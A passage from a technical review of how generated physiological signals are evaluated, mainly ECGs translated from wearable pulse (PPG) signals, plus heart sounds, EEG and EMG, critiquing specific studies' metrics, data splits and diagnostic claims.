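The framework's eight main measures include both classifier tests, FID and a related distance, comparisons of frequency content, and a measure of how much information the leads share. Devogelaere left point-by-point error and PRD out of the main evaluation because ECGs vary naturally and small shifts in time distort the scores. The eight measures don't include PR intervals, ST levels or wave heights, and the framework has no test for copied patients, so researchers who use it would have to add those checks.

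## ECG made from a pulse sensor, and checks for heart sounds, EEG and EMG

Translation models generate an ECG from a photoplethysmogram (PPG), the optical pulse signal that many wearables record. The sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes as each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels. Translation is harder than reconstructing missing ECG leads from measured ones, because all leads record the heart's voltage, while the pulse is a mechanical effect of the heartbeat.

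### What a pulse can determine

A pulse mainly shows when the heart beats. Let $R_k$ be the time of R wave number $k$ and $d_k$ the delay until its pulse reaches the sensor. The time between two pulses is then

$$(R_{k+1} + d_{k+1}) - (R_k + d_k) = (R_{k+1} - R_k) + (d_{k+1} - d_k).$$

A constant delay between the R wave and the pulse doesn't affect the interval between pulses. If the delay changes from 200 to 210 ms from one beat to the next, the interval is wrong by only 10 ms, which is small compared with the irregularity of atrial fibrillation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite the strong correlation between pulse intervals and RR intervals in *CLEP-GAN* as a reason to think translation is feasible. The exact position of each R wave is less certain, because it depends on the delay itself. A very early heartbeat may also pump too little blood to produce a visible pulse.

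The pulse does not determine the ST level. An infarction can weaken the pulse signal, but so can blood loss, cold fingers or a loose strap, and a weak signal doesn't show which wall of the heart is affected. If two patients have the same pulse and only one has an ST elevation, no model can identify that patient from the pulse alone. Because the pulse starts only after the ventricles contract, it also provides little information about the PR interval. It provides similarly little about the width and height of the QRS complex.

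A translation model fills in these parts from its training data. When the pulse is regular, the model usually adds P waves, because most people with a regular rhythm have them. A doctor may then treat the regular rhythm and the P waves as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the P waves are only a guess based on the rhythm.

### One classifier, three signals

*A Physics-Aware Diffusion Framework for Robust ECG Synthesis* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) uses the physics of blood flow to try to make such guesses more realistic. The model passes the pulse through layers that imitate a fluid as packets that move forward, move backward or stay in place, and collide without losing mass or momentum. A diffusion model then generates a single-lead ECG from the output of these layers. Replacing the fluid layers with ordinary ones raised the heart-rate error from 1.26 to 3.85 beats per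 minute. A training term also links the slope of the ECG to the momentum of the simulated blood, but conservation laws for blood don't determine that slope, so the model has to learn the link from data. The physics may improve the timing of the generated ECG, but it doesn't provide a measurement of ST level.

To test the diagnoses, Qiu and colleagues trained VGG-19, a standard image-recognition network, on real ECGs. Without retraining it, they applied it to four-second windows of real ECGs, generated ECGs and the raw pulse signal. One task was to distinguish atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm. The other was to distinguish five serious rhythm problems: asystole (no heartbeat), a slow heart rate, a fast heart rate, ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles) and ventricular fibrillation (ventricles that quiver without pumping).

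| | Real ECG | Generated ECG | Raw PPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atrial fibrillation** | | | |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| Precision | 0.971 | 0.929 | 0.859 |
| Recall | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.949 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.946 |
| **Five rhythm problems** | | | |
| Macro F1 | 0.781 | 0.791 | 0.717 |
| Macro AUROC | 0.931 | 0.924 | 0.885 |
| Recall, asystole | 0.519 | 0.806 | 0.515 |
| Recall, slow heart rate | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.832 |
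| Recall, fast heart rate | 0.883 | 0.925 | 0.782 |
| Recall, ventricular tachycardia | 0.650 | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Recall, ventricular fibrillation | 0.900 | 0.671 | 0.761 |

The classifier was right on 88.3 percent of the raw pulse windows, although it had never been trained on pulse signals. Translation therefore accounts for only part of the 94.7 percent accuracy on generated ECGs. Much of what the classifier needs to detect atrial fibrillation is in the timing of the beats, which both signals share. Translation mainly reduced false alarms. Based on the published figures, the classifier reported atrial fibrillation in about 20 percent of normal windows with the raw pulse, 10 percent with generated ECGs and 4 percent with real ones.

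In the second task, the classifier's macro F1 is slightly higher on generated ECGs than on real ones. But it detects only 67 percent of ventricular fibrillation, the deadliest of these rhythms, in generated ECGs, compared with 90 percent in real ECGs and 76 percent in the raw pulse signal. Some of the drop from the raw pulse may come from scores shifting across the alarm threshold, since the AUROC for ventricular fibrillation was 0.931 on generated ECGs and 0.915 on the pulse.

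The likely reason is that the heart pumps no blood in either asystole or ventricular fibrillation, so the pulse disappears in both. The heart has no electrical activity in asystole and chaotic electrical activity in ventricular fibrillation, but the generator can't distinguish the two from the pulse signal. The distinction matters because an electric shock can stop ventricular fibrillation but doesn't help in asystole.

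The high macro F1 depends on asystole, where the classifier's recall on real ECGs was only 0.519. Without that class, the average F1 would be 0.815 for real ECGs, 0.798 for generated ones and 0.748 for the pulse. The low recall may come from how the data were prepared. Qiu and colleagues scaled every window to run from −1 to 1, which turns the faint noise on a flat line into large waves. The recordings also come from a competition on false alarms in intensive care, and Qiu and colleagues don't say whether they removed the false alarms. If they didn't, some windows labeled asystole show a beating heart.

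### Is the pulse comparison fair?

The raw-PPG result measures how well an ECG classifier works on the wrong kind of signal, though Qiu and colleagues call it a lower bound. A pulse signal never has P waves, and their absence from an ECG is a sign of atrial fibrillation, so the classifier may raise false alarms on healthy pulses for that reason alone. As with reconstructed leads, translating a pulse into an ECG adds no information about the patient, so an ideal classifier trained on pulses would do at least as well as any classifier does on the generated ECGs.

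The results for atrial fibrillation may also be inflated. According to ppg-beats' *MIMIC PERform AF Dataset*, the test data come from 35 critically ill adults, 19 of them in atrial fibrillation, with 20 minutes of recording each. That gives about 10,500 windows, but windows from the same patient aren't independent. Qiu and colleagues don't describe keeping each patient's windows together when they divided the data. They also trained the generator on the MIMIC-III waveform database, which is the source of these recordings, so the training data may have included some of these patients' real ECGs.

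Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *PPGFlowECG*, made a fairer comparison on the same 35 patients. They separated the patients used for training from those used for testing, and compared their generated ECGs with models designed for pulse signals:

| Input and model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse, model by Shen and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Pulse, PaPaGei | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Generated ECG | 0.82 | 0.87 |
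| Generated ECG, generator trained on another dataset | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Generated ECGs did better here too, but the test used only seven patients, a fifth of the 35. Each contributed about 14 percent of the test data on average, so one patient could account for the whole gap between 0.69 and 0.82. The pulse models may also be weak, since a program that always answered "atrial fibrillation" would also get an accuracy of 0.54 if all patients contributed equally.

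A generated ECG may be more useful to doctors than to classifiers, because doctors learn to read ECGs. *Long-term electrocardiogram and wrist-based photoplethysmogram recordings with annotated atrial fibrillation episodes*, a dataset from eight patients, included ECGs because doctors have no guidelines for reading rhythm problems from a pulse. Fang and colleagues asked five cardiologists to look for atrial fibrillation in 100 segments, half of which showed it:

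| What the cardiologists saw | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse alone | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Pulse and generated ECG | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Pulse and real ECG | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The cardiologists could skip segments, which distorts the published accuracies. If they had answered equally often for segments with atrial fibrillation and normal segments, their accuracy with the pulse alone would be 0.77, the average of 0.68 and 0.85. The published accuracy is higher, which suggests that they skipped segments with atrial fibrillation more often. With the generated ECG, the same average is 0.90, so the generated ECG may have helped more than the published accuracies suggest. It also led to false alarms in 12 percent of normal segments, compared with 7 percent for the real ECG.

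Converting the pulse signal to ECG makes little difference when only heart rate is needed. Fang and colleagues estimated heart rate with an average error of 2.16 beats per minute from the raw pulse and 1.80 from the generated ECG.

### PPG2ECG: better timing, uncertain intervals

*PPG2ECG* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) guides its model with equations that simulate a heartbeat and the delayed pulse that follows it. It trains and tests the model on separate patients from a dataset of 118,385 emergency visits at Stanford.

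| Measure | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, in standard deviations | Signal | 1.07 |
| Correlation | Signal | 0.19 |
| R waves matched within 50 ms, F1 | Feature | 0.74 |
| Heart-rate error | Feature | 3.9 beats per minute |
| PR interval error | Feature | 59.9 ms |
| QRS duration error | Feature | 38.6 ms |
| QT interval error | Feature | 29.3 ms |
| ST level error, in standard deviations | Feature | 0.14 |
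| Macro AUROC over six groups of diseases | Diagnostic, in part | 0.633 |

The RMSE is worse than a flat line's. Wang, Wang and colleagues scaled every real window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a flat line at 0 has an RMSE of exactly 1. By the earlier formula relating MSE to correlation, a model with a correlation of 0.19 would minimize its error by shrinking every wave to about a fifth of its proper size.

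Yet the model is clearly more useful than a flat line, because it places most R waves within 50 ms of the correct position. On that check, the comparison model CardioFlow had an F1 of 0.28, and PPG2ECG without the simulated heartbeat had 0.62. The gain in waveform accuracy is less certain. In this study, PPGFlowECG had a mean absolute error of 0.87 and PPG2ECG had 0.71, but Fang and colleagues had reported 0.73 for their own model on the same dataset.

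The interval errors are too large for several diagnoses. The normal range of the PR interval is only 80 ms wide, so an average error of 60 ms makes it almost impossible to recognize first-degree AV block. An error of 39 ms in QRS duration can turn a normal value into one that suggests bundle branch block. The program that finds the waves contributes some of this error. The QT error is smaller, perhaps because the QT interval depends strongly on heart rate, which the pulse sensor can measure.

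The ST error of 0.14 is hard to judge because the scaling removed the millivolt units. Most patients also have an ST level near zero, so a model that always drew a flat ST segment might have a similar error. Wang, Wang and colleagues don't report how well guessing the average would do for any of these features.

Only the disease classification approaches the diagnostic level. The generated ECG scored a macro AUROC of 0.633, against 0.543 for PaPaGei using the pulse, but there is no result for real ECGs. The labels are billing codes for the whole hospital visit, so a patient with a code for atrial fibrillation may have had a normal rhythm during the ten seconds tested. Two of the six groups, atherosclerosis and disease of the aorta, are not diagnoses that doctors make from an ECG, and a classifier could score above chance on them by picking up signs of age. For AV block and left bundle branch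 block, which doctors do diagnose from an ECG, the generated ECG scored 0.656 and the pulse 0.653. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe the test as a check of clinical usefulness, not as support for using the model to make diagnoses.

### Heart sounds: the right rhythm without the murmur

Heart sounds, EEG and EMG have no PR interval or ST segment, so they need different feature-level checks. The review by Bao and colleagues, which analyzes 120 of its 256 studies in depth, describes what the checks should cover for each.

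A phonocardiogram is a recording of heart sounds. Its main landmarks are two sounds that valves make as they close. It may also contain a murmur, which is the noise of turbulent blood flow, often caused by a faulty valve. A good generated recording has the two sounds at the right times and reproduces any murmur correctly. A model that removes a faint murmur along with the background noise makes the recording sound cleaner, but it can also remove evidence of valve disease.

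Bao, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation*, measured a similar loss in synthesis. They trained a diffusion model to generate four-second clips labeled normal or abnormal, and designed three simple checks:

- **Cycle length:** the time after which the loudness pattern repeats. The median was 0.845 seconds for generated clips and 0.802 for real ones.
- **Rhythm score:** how closely the loudness pattern matches itself after one cycle. The medians were 0.368 and 0.460.
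- **Explosion score:** the loudest moment divided by the median loudness, which is high if a clip contains sudden bangs. The medians were 39.0 and 31.2.

None of these checks detects a murmur. A metronome ticking every 0.8 seconds would have a perfect cycle length and a rhythm score of about 0.8, well above the scores of real hearts.

A classifier trained on real clips recognized 87.4 percent of real abnormal clips but only 70.4 percent of generated ones. For normal clips, it did slightly better on generated ones (95.2 percent against 93.6 percent). Many generated clips therefore had a plausible heartbeat but lacked the requested abnormality. Bao, Bi and colleagues warn that keeping only the most plausible clips could make this worse, because such a filter may remove murmurs.

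Two cardiologists considered 80 and 85 percent of the generated heart-sound clips plausible, but they couldn't reliably identify the abnormal ones. They recognized only two and one of the ten generated abnormal clips. They also recognized only five and three of the 20 real abnormal clips, so their low recall on generated clips doesn't by itself show a fault in the generator. The four-second clips may be too short, and a recording labeled abnormal can contain stretches without a murmur.

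### EEG and EMG: the right waves at the wrong time

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. It has no regular beat, so researchers often measure band power, the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies. They also measure event-related responses, small voltage changes that follow an event such as a sound.

A single response is usually hidden in the background activity. Suppose the response is 5 µV high and the background has a standard deviation of 20 µV. Averaging 100 repetitions reduces that standard deviation to 20/√100 = 2 µV, which makes the response visible. If a model generates the same response at a random time in each repetition, every trace can look right, but the average is nearly flat.

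Band power would not reveal this error, because a wave $A\cos(2\pi f t + \varphi)$ has a power of $A^2/2$ whatever its timing $\varphi$. A model that removes noise might instead preserve the timing but halve the amplitude of the alpha waves, which have a frequency of about 8 to 12 Hz and are strongest when a person rests with closed eyes. The trace would look clean but have only a quarter of its original alpha power. A study that depends on both timing and power therefore needs to check both.

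An electromyogram (EMG) records electrical activity from muscles, which comes in irregular bursts. Matching individual peaks makes little sense because they differ every time a person repeats a movement. The useful information is which muscle is active, when and how strongly. Suppose a model generates realistic bursts for the muscles that open and close the hand but swaps the two channels. The bursts would have the right strength and frequencies, but an artificial hand would open when its user wanted to close it. A burst that comes 200 ms late can look just as realistic and still make the hand drop an object. Bao and colleagues therefore want EMG checks to test whether the signal matches the intended movement.

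### Five kinds of evidence and a rule for choosing them

Bao and colleagues sort checks for all these signals into five kinds:

- **Signal similarity** compares a generated signal with its real counterpart.
- **Dataset distribution** compares a whole collection of generated signals with a real collection.
- **Physiological validity** concerns features with a biological meaning, such as intervals, murmurs or burst timing.
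- **Task utility** measures whether the signals help with the intended job, such as training a classifier or controlling a device.
- **Generalization and robustness** covers tests on other patients, hospitals and devices, and checks for copied training data.

The first two belong to the signal level, the third belongs to the feature level, and the fourth includes diagnostic checks. The last tests whether the other results hold outside the original dataset.

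Bao and colleagues don't require every study to provide all five. Their rule is that the evidence should fit the claim, and they set priorities for each use:

| Use | Evidence to provide first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Better results on unseen real data than with real training data alone | Test data leaking into training, or a classifier that learns shortcuts |
| Restoration | Agreement with the reference, and intact wave shapes, events or frequencies | Smoothing that removes an abnormality |
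| Translation | A realistic output that fits the source, with uncertainty where several outputs fit | Features that the source doesn't support |
| Synthesis | The requested condition, valid physiology, variety and tests on outside data | Too few patterns, or exaggerated claims of realism |

Reconstructing missing leads counts as restoration in this scheme, but it has the same main risk as translation when the measured leads contain little information about the missing ones.

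The rule avoids unnecessary checks. If synthetic EMG recordings make an artificial hand respond more accurately in a proper test with new users, experts don't need to judge whether each recording looks real. A model that only estimates heart rate from a pulse signal doesn't need an infarction test.

The pulse-to-ECG translation studies by Qiu and colleagues and by Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the output extensively but didn't report its uncertainty. Both models can generate many ECGs from one pulse signal, so the studies could have shown where those ECGs differ.

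Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to turn ECGs back into pulses and used it to guide the model that generates ECGs from pulses. Comparing the reconstructed pulse with the original could reveal a missing heartbeat, but it couldn't reliably reveal an invented ST elevation, because ECGs with and without the elevation can correspond to the same pulse.

### Modest claims and missing thresholds

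The rule's main weakness is that authors choose the claim. A team that describes its ECGs as training data can skip the tests of physiology, and others may later use the same ECGs to evaluate a diagnostic program. A doctor may also see an ECG without knowing how narrow the claim was. The evidence for a translation model may cover only rhythm, but the model's output still includes an ST segment, which the doctor may read.

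A paper's summary can also claim more than its tests support. In their plain-language summary, Qiu and colleagues promise "doctor-ready" ECGs, but their diagnostic tests cover only rhythm problems and involve no doctors. Under the rule, they would need either to narrow the description or to test ST level, conduction and voltage. Bao and colleagues ask authors to state the intended use, the features the model should preserve and how they divided the data, which would make such mismatches easier to notice.

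The rule also sets no thresholds. Wang, Wang and colleagues provide evidence of physiological validity, but their PR error of 60 ms, though the lowest of the five models they compared, is still too large to diagnose first-degree AV block. Their average QT error is about three times the 10 ms change that the FDA treats as clinically significant. The right limit depends on the signal and the diagnosis, so a general review can't set a single one. But researchers can choose a limit before testing, based on the diagnosis they want to support, so that an improvement over earlier models isn't mistaken for sufficient accuracy.
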